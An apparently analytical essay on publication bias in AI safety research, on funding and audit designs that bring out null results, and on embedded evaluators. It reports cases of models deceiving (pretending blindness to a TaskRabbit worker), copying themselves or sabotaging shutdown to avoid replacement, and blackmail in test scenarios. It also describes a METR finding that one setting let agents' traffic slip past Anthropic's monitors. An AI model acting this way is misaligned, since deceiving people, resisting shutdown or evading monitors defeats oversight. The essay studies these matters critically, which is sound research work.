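Linear probes that work on harmful prompts may not be able to detect a deceptive model. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two probes that other researchers had trained to detect deception. The probes often gave false positives when a model was being sarcastic or translating someone else's lie as instructed.

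### When the disappointing result is finding nothing

Researchers get attention when they find scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If they look for it and get a null result, a year of work may look wasted.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers and others collected such stories without working out how often apt combinations would occur by chance.

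Like other ape-language researchers, the psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, could learn language. He recorded every interaction between Nim and the trainers, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs they wanted to see. After Terrace published his negative results, funders withdrew from the field. His case shows why a null result can be hard to publish even when no one's contract includes a milestone, since the researcher's colleagues may lose their grants too.

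Summerfield and colleagues, who all worked at AISI, see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model. In a study of models that cheated at chess, the definition of cheating included unexpected moves, which might have been just bad ones.

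They also found that none of the main studies they reviewed as evidence of scheming had yet passed formal peer review. Most of the work came from a small, overlapping group of researchers who were sincerely worried about advanced AI and might therefore read too much into ambiguous behavior.

Alarming results also spread easily. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes a 2025 lecture in which Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning that researchers would replace it. Hinton concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". A study in which the chatbot did not copy itself would have made a less interesting story for a lecture.

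Researchers also make many choices that can affect how alarming a result looks. When Gupta and colleagues changed only how an AI judge scored one set of model answers, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A team that tried several judges and reported only the highest figure would be reporting selectively, though Gupta and colleagues don't accuse anyone of this.

### The case for publishing alarming examples

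One researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers accepted much of what Summerfield and colleagues wrote, but argued that the right evidence depends on the question. In the researcher's view, estimating how often a model will misbehave requires careful comparisons, but one counterexample is enough to test the claim that a model always follows its rules. The researcher said Anthropic's blackmail study was a test of that second kind, and that its report disclosed how artificial the scenario was.

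This is a good defence of publishing individual failures, but it also helps explain why null results go missing. If one example of blackmail disproves a claim of perfect behavior, a hundred scenarios without blackmail can seem hardly worth writing up. Yet they matter a great deal to anyone judging the size of the risk. Suppose ten groups each test 50 scenarios, and a model misbehaves in 1% of them. If the groups publish only the five failures, every example is real, but a regulator can't tell whether the model misbehaves in 1% of such scenarios or in most.

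Another defence, based on precaution, is that missing a real danger could be far worse than raising a false alarm, and that companies have used calls for more evidence to delay rules on tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues agree that weak evidence can justify monitoring, outside testing and incident reports, but object to describing it as strong. A field that publishes its null results can still act early, and people may be more willing to believe its next warning.

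*Scheming in the wild* (2026) proposes collecting incidents from real use, which would avoid contrived scenarios. But like a list of alarming experiments, a list of incidents doesn't show how common the behavior is unless researchers also know how many interactions had no incident.

None of this shows how many null results researchers have withheld about scheming by AI models, or that funders prefer alarming findings. Researchers do publish results that make earlier findings less alarming. Gupta and colleagues cite one example, in which Rajamanoharan and Nanda followed up on a study where models had sabotaged attempts to shut them down. They found that much of the behavior came from ambiguous instructions and the models' incentive to finish their tasks.

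The same two researchers therefore worked on the DeepMind report, the paper with Kantamneni and this follow-up. Established researchers may find it easier to publish failures than a new team on its first grant would, but three examples aren't enough to show that.

### Where can a failure be published?

Most peer-reviewed safety research appears at machine learning conferences, where papers usually compare scores on shared tests. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that 93.8% of 2,182 safety papers from 2020–2025 relied on automated metrics. This reliance suits papers that can report a higher score than the last one, though it doesn't make null results unpublishable, since a metric can also show that a method failed. In the announcement *An Alignment Journal*, managing editors Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel say that work often has a poor chance at these conferences if it doesn't improve scores on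 a recognised benchmark.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, say that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, for much the same reasons as other scientists. They give no count. But ICML accepted both the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, so conferences will publish failures, at least when the method is popular and the tests are thorough.

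Smaller events have tried to do more. NeurIPS, another large conference, hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 on preregistration, in which researchers record their plans before running an experiment. A later NeurIPS workshop ran a "debunking challenge" for papers that tested common beliefs about deep learning. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams note that such initiatives have attracted few submissions compared with the main conferences.

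Posting on an online forum takes less work than publishing a paper. Smith and colleagues posted their SAE results as informal "snippets" that they didn't think suited a paper, and other researchers could read them immediately. But an alarming anecdote is just as easy to post, which is one of Summerfield and colleagues' complaints. Without peer review, readers also have to judge for themselves whether a method failed or the team used it badly.

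The Alignment Journal, which began inviting papers in 2026, says it wants more negative results, including counterexamples, refutations of published work and attempts at a formal theory that failed for a clear reason. But it rejects tests of models' abilities or tendencies without review unless they come with a theoretical or conceptual advance, so a careful study that looked for scheming and found none could easily fall outside its scope.

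A reader asked whether the journal would accept experiments before their results existed. An editor called this a low priority because the journal mainly wants theoretical work, which is less vulnerable to publication bias. Riedel later agreed that selective reporting was a real problem, but said fighting it would require journals to adopt compulsory preregistration together. The journal also had no plans yet to publish replications of experiments.

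### A registry of planned safety experiments

*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes a more direct solution, a public registry where researchers would submit their plans before starting. Anyone could then see which experiments had started but never produced a paper. A linked journal could also promise to publish the results whatever they were, an arrangement that other sciences call a Registered Report.

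The registry would also stop teams from unknowingly repeating each other's failures, and AI systems that do research could learn from thousands of small null results that no person has time to read. Chauhan argues in *Dead Science Walking* that AI systems that learn from a literature full of successes may propose ideas that have already failed, then add their own overconfident papers to the record.

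The proposal's author nevertheless concluded that the registry probably wasn't a very good idea. A failed experiment is useful only if the team was competent, so experts would have to spend time reviewing the entries. Companies would keep much of their work private. Some plans might be dangerous to publish, and leaving them out could draw attention to the gaps. Many researchers would also need to join before the registry was worth consulting.

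AI tools have since made it much easier to write up a failed experiment, which weakens the objection that doing so takes too long. They have also made it easier to submit poor work, so the shortage of competent reviewers may now be the larger obstacle. As cheaper alternatives, the author suggested that respected researchers encourage others to publish failures and that funders offer small grants for writing them up.

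### How to measure what is missing

The quickest study would apply the method Briggs and colleagues used in political science to alignment papers, with a language model reading the abstracts. If abstracts reporting only null results were as rare as in political science, about 37 of the 2,182 papers in *Whose Safety?* would have one.

Deciding what counts as null would be the difficult part. Alignment papers often don't test a stated hypothesis, and a paper titled "SAEs do not beat linear probes" reports a clear finding even though that finding is a failure for SAEs. The model could instead answer two narrower questions, whether the method a team hoped would work beat the best simple alternative and whether the danger the team looked for appeared.

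Such a count would include only published papers. To find unpublished results, researchers could follow up every project that a funder or fellowship programme had approved, as the TESS studies did. If 43% of the Alignment Project's first-round projects ended in failure or a null result, the same share as in the later TESS study, there would be about 26 to trace. With that many, researchers could estimate the share of these results that were published to within about 20 percentage points, enough to distinguish a field that publishes a fifth of its failures from one that publishes most of them.

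An experiment could test whether funders and conference reviewers prefer alarming results. Researchers could send them descriptions of the same invented study, as Chopra and colleagues did with economists. Half would read that a model schemed in 12% of runs, and half that it never did. Participants might reasonably consider the first result more urgent, so the researchers should ask them to rate the quality of the methods separately. If they rated identical methods as better when the model schemed, that would be direct evidence of bias against null results.

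## Which ways of paying for research get failures reported?

The best evidence favors paying for a report whatever its findings and withholding some of the money until it arrives. One British programme that does this has published nearly all the research it funded. It also runs its own journal and monitors its projects closely, so nobody knows how much the withheld money contributes to that result. Other arrangements change when a journal decides to publish, what a team must announce in advance, or how much a team loses if it fails.

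### Promising publication before the results exist

A Registered Report is a paper that a journal accepts based on its question and methods, before the results exist. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish whatever the team finds, so the team doesn't need a positive result to get published. After the study, the reviewers check that the team followed the plan.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard papers that tested hypotheses. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

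Unpublished failures alone probably can't explain a gap that large. Suppose that out of 100 psychology studies, 44 support their first hypothesis and 56 fail to. For 96% of the published papers to be successes, only about two of the 56 failures could be published. Even in the worse period at TESS, about a fifth of null results were published. Some psychologists therefore probably turned failures into successes, for instance by changing the hypothesis or the analysis after seeing the data.

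The two groups of papers may also have tested different ideas. A psychologist who doubts a famous finding has good reason to choose a Registered Report, because the promise of publication matters most to someone who expects a null result. Scheel and colleagues consider a reduction in publication bias and false positives a plausible but unproven part of the explanation. In a doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) noted that there was still little evidence on whether the format worked as intended.

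A funder can combine the two decisions, so that a team whose plan passes review receives both a grant and a promise of publication. The Children's Tumor Foundation, a US charity, and the journal *PLOS ONE* began such a scheme in 2017. But a promise of publication removes only one reason to hide a failure. If the team with the invented monitor had that promise but still needed a 90% detection rate to receive its £600,000, it would have almost as much reason to leave out the 58%.

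Reviewing a plan also takes time, and a team that waits four months for approval may find that the AI model it meant to test is out of date.

AI researchers could also cheat more easily than psychologists. A psychologist who needs 500 participants can't easily run the study in secret before submitting the plan, but an alignment team can test a monitor in an afternoon and then submit a plan for an experiment it already knows will succeed. Reviewers could prevent this by requiring a test on data that somebody else holds, or on a model that its developer has not yet released.

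### Registering the test in advance

Registration is a weaker version of the same idea. Researchers record their plan and main outcome in a public registry before they start, but nobody promises to publish the results. Outsiders can see that the study exists, so silence about its results is more suspicious than in Dye's model.

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of NIH, began registering its large trials around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 of these trials, all of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. The 25 later trials were all registered before publication, and only two (8%) found a benefit.

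Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the data, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48–56%), which is close to the earlier success rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations and thought most of them unlikely:

| Possible reason for fewer successes | What the trials show |
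|---|---|
| Later trials compared drugs with effective alternatives instead of placebos | About the same share used placebos (60% before 2000, 64% after) |
| Companies stopped supporting the trials | 23 of the 25 later trials had company money or medicines |
| Journals began to publish more failures | The institute's large trials nearly always reached print |
| Drug companies ran out of good new drugs | The US regulator had already approved all the treatments |
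| Ordinary care improved, leaving new treatments less to add | Possible; outcomes for heart patients did keep improving |
| The institute took more control of trial design | Possible; it was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials |

The older trials also more often measured a stand-in for illness, such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery. Going by the outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, about 16 of the 30 older trials did this, compared with only four of the later ones. A drug can often improve a stand-in without preventing any heart attacks, so one would expect more successes in the older group.

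This difference can't explain the whole decline, because successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21 among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events. But three of those seven successes used deaths from any cause as their main outcome, which makes it hard to choose a flattering measure afterwards. Those treatments probably worked, and later trials had to improve on care that already included treatments like them.

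Registration therefore probably explains some of the fall, but the study can't show how much. Registration began for all the trials at about the same time, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have had the same effect. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't establish that registration was the cause.

Registering a trial costs little, and funders can enforce it. In 2020, Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC) began threatening to suspend payments for unregistered trials. According to *Top UK medical research funder achieves 100% clinical trial registration*, a report by the trial transparency campaign group TranspariMED, the MRC had to warn only three researchers that it was drafting suspension letters, and all three registered their trials before it sent them. The share of trials registered before recruiting any patients rose from 56% to 94%.

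Researchers can still get around the rule by registering late. Wellcome, a British charity that funds medical research, found in its monitoring for 2018–2023 that 30 of 122 registered trials had been registered only after they started. Other researchers register one main outcome and report another. Ellis (2025), in *Improving Research Transparency and Efficiency through Mandatory Publication of Study Results*, cites a study of late-stage cancer trials in which 19% had changed their main outcome, and 70% of those did not mention the change in their papers. Readers can detect such a change only by comparing the paper with the registry entry.

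Registration doesn't make anyone publish, either. *New research transparency data on UK clinical trials published* (2026), from the Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees the ethical review of trials in Britain, reports that 94% of the trials approved in 2024 were registered or were being registered. But the teams behind only 32% of the trials that ended in 2023 told the HRA that they had published results on a registry. The teams behind another 24% never sent in the final report that would have shown whether they had. On 28 April 2026, it became a legal requirement to register a drug trial and publish a summary of its results within 12 months.

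### Paying for the report and not for the outcome

Britain's Health Technology Assessment (HTA) programme pays for research on which treatments and tests the National Health Service should use. Its contracts require each team to write a full account of the project, about 50,000 words on average. The programme publishes these accounts in its own journal if the editors think the work is good enough, whether the results are positive, negative or unclear. *Funders and regulators are more important than journals in fixing the waste* (Glasziou and Chalmers, 2017) says that the programme withholds the final 10% of each grant until the full report is available.

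Turner, Wright and colleagues (2013), in *Publication rate for funded studies from a major UK health research funder*, traced 628 Health Technology Assessment (HTA) projects. Of those commissioned after 2002, 98% had published their report or were about to, up from 94% for earlier projects. Most of the 628 were reviews of existing evidence, which can't fail in the way an experiment can. Of the 201 that collected new data, 90% had published or were about to, across the whole period.

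*Time to publication for NIHR HTA programme-funded research* (Chinnery, Young and colleagues, 2013) found that 94% of trials funded by the UK's Health Technology Assessment (HTA) programme had published their results, which is a high rate for medical research. An earlier study had found 68% for trials funded by NIH. The HTA programme's own journal seems to account for much of the difference. Only 63% of the programme's projects with new data had appeared in any other journal, although researchers didn't always tell the programme about their other papers. Trials that appeared only in the HTA journal also tended to have higher p-values, so the journal was publishing less impressive results that might otherwise have gone unpublished.

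The effect of withholding the 10% is harder to isolate. The programme also chooses questions that doctors want answered, and its staff help projects that run into trouble. Its early projects already had a publication rate of 94%, which left little room for improvement. Staff at the centre that manages the programme carried out both studies, and neither had a control group.

Withholding part of a grant until results are reported may not be enough to get them reported. Alix-Doucet, Vinatier and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of interventional clinical trial results in an academic center*, followed up 93 completed studies run by Rennes University Hospital and found that only 36 (39%) had published their main results. Six of the studies that had reported nothing had grants from the French health ministry, which releases the last 10% after the team reports its results, so the hospital was leaving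 €261,047 unclaimed.

Researchers on five of the six cases said they were still working towards publication. Six cases can't show whether withholding money increased reporting, but they show that withholding it doesn't guarantee reporting. The money may matter more to a hospital's finance office than to the doctor who has to write the paper.

The most common reason the Rennes researchers gave for not publishing was lack of time. Only three said it was because the results were negative. But after adjusting for factors such as size and budget, Alix-Doucet and colleagues found that the odds of publication were almost five times as high for studies with positive results. Researchers who are short of time seem more likely to make time for positive results. A funder could pay for a month or two of writing at the end of the grant, as well as holding money back.

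The MRC did better by checking whether findings had been reported. Of 58 trials that had ended at least two years earlier, researchers had made findings public for 91%, according to TranspariMED, though for only 45% within a year. The MRC threatened to suspend funding over trial registration, but to get results published, its staff audited the trials and wrote to researchers who were late.

Wellcome's rules set a stronger penalty, since researchers who ignored them could lose the right to apply for more money. But of the 32 trials that had finished more than a year before Wellcome's check in September 2023, 20 had no summary of results in a registry. A decade earlier, Wellcome also withheld 10% of each grant. The BMJ's *Re: All trials must be registered and the results published* (2013), a letter comparing British funders, explains that researchers could collect that money by sending Wellcome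 an end-of-grant report, without publishing anything.

| Studies | What encouraged reporting | Share reported | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTA projects commissioned after 2002 | Contract, in-house journal, last 10% withheld | 98% | Full report, published or about to be |
| MRC trials at least two years after ending | Audits and reminders | 91% | Findings made public anywhere |
| Rennes hospital studies | Last 10% withheld on some grants | 39% | Main results published |
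| Wellcome trials more than a year after ending | Possible loss of future grants | 38% | Summary posted in a registry |
| UK trials that ended in 2023 | Official policy, not yet law | 32% | Results on a registry, by the trials' own account |

These percentages are not a ranking, because a trial published in a leading journal could still count as a failure under Wellcome's rule. But the two funders at the top both followed up individual projects until they had an answer.

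Ellis would make reporting a condition of every US federal research grant. A team would either publish in a journal that accepts null results or disclose its hypothesis, methods and results to the funding agency. He calls Registered Reports the "Cadillac" version of this policy. His proposal exempts anything that would reveal intellectual property or trade secrets, and that exemption could be very wide in AI safety. A company could argue that explaining how its monitor failed would reveal how its models work. A narrower rule could exempt only those details and still require the company to report the failure.

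Even when a funder pays for reports, teams may write thin ones or omit tests that the agreement didn't mention. Projects that end early can also go unreported. Thirteen HTA projects stopped early, mostly for practical reasons such as recruiting too few patients, and none will produce a report. A funder with stage gates closes projects on purpose, so it should pay each team it drops to write up what went wrong.

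### Making failure less costly

A funder can also try to reduce how much a failure harms a team. In Manso's model, this encourages experiments, and two studies have tested the idea.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, funds biologists for five years at a time and usually renews the award at least once. Its first review is lenient, and scientists who aren't renewed receive two more years of funding while they look for other support. A typical NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a defined project, and a team that has little to show at the end may not get another.

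In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi proposed three projects to the NIH. Reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent almost all his effort on it anyway. Capecchi later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't got strong results in time. The work won him a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize.

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009; journal version 2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared HHMI's scientists with similar NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%. They also had 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work. One would expect this pattern from scientists who were taking more risks.

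HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could observe, but HHMI's selectors may have recognised promise that doesn't show up in a publication record. HHMI scientists may also have had more money, and their status may have attracted citations.

Ederer and Manso's *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental* (2013) avoided these problems with a laboratory experiment. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand and could either keep to a strategy that made a modest profit or look for a better one. One group received a fixed wage, another received a share of all their profits, and a third received a share of their profits from only the second half, so early losses did not reduce their pay.

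InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* reports on an experiment in which 80% of participants whose early failures did not reduce their pay ended up in the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those who earned a share of all their profits. Researchers in Shanghai and Singapore have since begun to repeat the experiment. *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, their entry in the public AEA RCT Registry of economics experiments, gave April 2026 as the end date.

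Both studies measured innovation rather than honesty. The computer recorded every lemonade seller's profits, so nobody could have hidden a loss. HHMI's scientists could leave out all their failures when they applied for renewal, because they submitted their five best papers from the past five years, chosen from an average of 29.

Tolerating failure may make it easier to admit, but a funder that wants to hear about failures still has to ask about them. HHMI, for example, could have asked for the five best papers and a page on the most informative thing that didn't work.

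A funder that tolerates failure will continue to pay some teams that are failing because they are lazy or mistaken. HHMI limits this by weighing results much more heavily in its second review than in its first. The funder also needs enough money to wait for results.

### Prizes

A prize ties payment to success even more tightly than a milestone payment does, because a team receives nothing unless it succeeds. In the online essay *AI safety prizes*, Delaney argues that prizes suit problems where nobody can predict the winner and anyone can verify a solution. In one of his examples, which closely resembles the invented monitor, teams would use a weak AI model to build a supervisor that catches harmful actions by a stronger, misaligned model. A winning supervisor would have to reach a minimum reliability within a fixed computing budget.

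If the organisers run that test themselves, teams can't hide a bad score from them. But the organisers would learn only that a team's entry had failed, not which ideas the team had abandoned. Delaney points out that competitors have little reason to share failed research directions, so several teams may waste time on the same one.

Suppose ten equally good teams compete for $1 million. Each has a 10% chance of winning, so its expected winnings are $100,000. One team discovers that a promising method doesn't work. Publishing this would save its rivals time. If that reduced the team's own chance of winning to 8%, its expected winnings would fall by $20,000. If the team instead said nothing and the other nine each spent $50,000 on the same method, they would waste $450,000 in total.

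Delaney suggests smaller prizes along the way for partial results that teams share, and for "promising failures". In this example, a $25,000 award for the first careful report of the dead end would make publishing worthwhile. Judges would have to decide which failures had been promising, or teams would collect awards for ideas they never expected to work.

Organisers can also choose bad winning conditions. A team might build a supervisor that does well on the organisers' test and nowhere else. Delaney doubts that anyone could specify a solution to the alignment problem precisely enough for a technical prize, and for that problem he would rely on a panel of experts. A panel can reject an entry that exploits the rules, but entrants may then learn to please the panel. His essay is an argument and contains no data on what past prize competitors disclosed.

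### What alignment funders ask for

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is one of the largest private funders of AI safety. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million in 2025. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and projects would usually last six months to two years. The call explains how to apply and what the money could pay for, but doesn't mention a duty to publish results or payments that depend on a report. The agreements that grantees sign could still include such terms.

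In the call, the funder did invite work that was likely to produce bad news. The topics it most wanted studied included attempts to break the safety training of language models and stress tests of the best current alignment methods. The funder also acknowledged that interpretability methods had rarely beaten simpler ones, and asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders. This may make researchers less worried about reporting another disappointing result. But researchers who win a grant to break a safety method may be reluctant to report that they failed to break it.

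Britain's Alignment Project already ties its payments to reports, so it is closer to the HTA model. It could move even closer by listing the planned tests in each agreement and requiring a result for every one, including any the team abandoned. The extra cost would be small because the fund's staff already read the reports. The fund could also publish the final reports itself, as HTA does, so that other researchers learn of the failures.

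### A $1 million grant on two sets of terms

The terms of funding can make a big difference to whether a failure gets reported. For example, a funder offers $1 million to the team with the invented monitor, and the monitor later fails on the newer model.

Under the first agreement, the funder pays $500,000 during the work and another $500,000 only if the result is positive. As before, the agreement doesn't specify which model counts, so the team can leave out the failed test.

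The second agreement lists the tests, including one on the newer model. The funder pays $50,000, or 5% of the grant, for success, and the other $950,000 for completing the tests and reporting the results, whatever they are. Because the team needs to pay salaries, the funder provides $850,000 during the work and keeps $100,000 until the report arrives.

| What the team does | Half the money for a positive result | 5% for success, the rest for testing and reporting |
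|---|---|---|
| Succeeds and reports it | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Fails and reports it | $500,000 | $950,000 |
| Fails and leaves out the failed test, undetected | $1,000,000 | Not possible, because the funder has the list |
| Fails and leaves out the failed test, detected | $500,000 | $850,000 |
| Fails and invents a passing score, undetected | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Fails and invents a passing score, detected | $500,000 | $850,000 |

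Under the first agreement, a team that hides its failure gains $500,000 if nobody notices. Under the second, the team would lose $100,000 by leaving out the test. It could gain only by falsifying a result, which is much more serious than omitting one, and it would gain at most $50,000.

If the funder has a 20% chance of detecting a hidden failure and its only penalty is to refuse the remaining money, hiding the failure under the first agreement gains the team an average of $400,000 (0.8 × $500,000). Inventing a score under the second gains it an average of $20,000 (0.8 × $50,000 − 0.2 × $100,000).

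Under the first agreement, a team gains by hiding a failure unless detection is certain, because it loses the same $500,000 whether it admits the failure or gets caught. Under the second, it gains only if the chance of detection is below a third. If the funder held back $200,000 instead of $100,000, a 20% chance of detection would be enough to remove the gain from hiding. But the team would then have to find another $100,000 for salaries until it finished the report, which a small non-profit might not be able to do.

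The second agreement encourages honest reporting but weakens the incentive to work hard. If hard work raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points, the team earns an average of $150,000 more by working hard under the first agreement, but $15,000 more under the second. The earlier condition for honest reporting also required the gap between pay for success and pay for failure to be large enough to make effort worthwhile, and $50,000 may be too small. The funder would then have to rely on the team's interest in the problem, its hope of another grant, or regular checks on its work.

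The second agreement also looks more expensive. If half of all projects fail and every team admits it, the average project costs $750,000 under the first agreement and $975,000 under the second. With $39 million, the funder could support 52 projects under the first agreement or 40 under the second.

But the first agreement saves money only when teams admit their failures. If four-fifths of the failed teams successfully claimed the other $500,000, the average cost per project would rise to $950,000. The funder could then afford 41 projects and would hear about roughly four failures. Under the second agreement, it would support 40 projects and hear about up to 20 failures.

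A team on the second set of terms could still protect itself by proposing tests only on models where it already expected the monitor to work. To prevent this, the funder could have an independent researcher approve the list of models. It could also require a test on whichever major model came out most recently before month ten, because the team wouldn't know in advance how the monitor would do on it.

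## Can outside evaluators and disclosure laws bring out withheld findings?

Outside inspectors report more bad news when the inspected company neither chooses nor pays them and somebody checks their work. The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India. AI evaluators rarely work under these conditions, because developers still decide who gets access. Disclosure laws could help, but their strictest reporting duties apply only after something has gone wrong.

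### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, which gave auditors a reason to be lenient. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

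For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change the audit terms for a randomly chosen group of about half of 473 factories. Each factory in this group had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

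The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges repeated readings in both groups. The table shows how often readings for airborne particles fell just below the legal limit (between 75% and 100% of it).

| Factories | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Repeat readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

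Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particle limit, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from using better firms.

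The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest factories cleaned up. The size of this effect is uncertain, since capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. The way the regulator enforced its limits probably explains why only the dirtiest factories responded. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases just over the limit.

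Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because they introduced most of them together. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The new system did not lead more factories to file an audit. About three in ten filed none in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that under the old system the factories that didn't file included some of the dirtiest.

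### Would the same reforms work for AI?

Illinois's SB 315 requires large AI developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). That wording lets the company choose its auditor, as Gujarat's old system did, which creates a similar conflict of interest. A state could instead collect a fee from every developer, assign the auditors itself and pay a second team to repeat some of their tests.

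Repeating a test may be easier for AI than for pollution, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, while a developer can save an exact copy of a model for the second team. But the result is harder to interpret for AI. Gujarat's auditors measured known pollutants against legal limits, whereas AI evaluators disagree about how to test for deception, and no law sets an acceptable rate of deception.

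Random assignment would also be harder with frontier models. The experiment drew on dozens of audit firms, but few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and those that can need time to learn each developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must learn a client's business. They also point out that auditors may protect their reputations better in a market with only a few firms, although American experience shows that this isn't enough without regulation.

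*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. It also proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body would serve the same purpose as the repeat visits in Gujarat, provided it could see the same evidence as the original auditor.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

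Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

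METR tried a limited version of this in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic so that the monitors ignored it. It also found a bug that left some agents' calls unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours. Anthropic's staff had not known about several of the weaknesses.

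Evaluators have also published conclusions that a developer would not have wanted. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material from Anthropic, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR was criticising the argument and had not shown that the models were dangerous, but its review is evidence that evaluators who are given access don't always endorse the developer's conclusions.

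In September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work with this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

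OpenAI followed with a pilot involving four organisations, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six Apollo staff will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* outlines a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

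Critics say OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion.

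Governments also test models. Their officials don't depend on a developer's fees, but they too need the developer's permission. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) describes a voluntary US framework that could give officials access to some models for up to 30 days before release.

### Who pays, and who can block a report?

Evaluators get their money from different sources. METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack, government institutes use public money, and Accenture and Goodfire are businesses. *Frontier AI Auditing* says the public can rarely see the contracts between developers and evaluators, so outsiders often can't check what an evaluator stands to gain.

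Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like a contractor's, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that its client might buy could have far more at stake than a fee.

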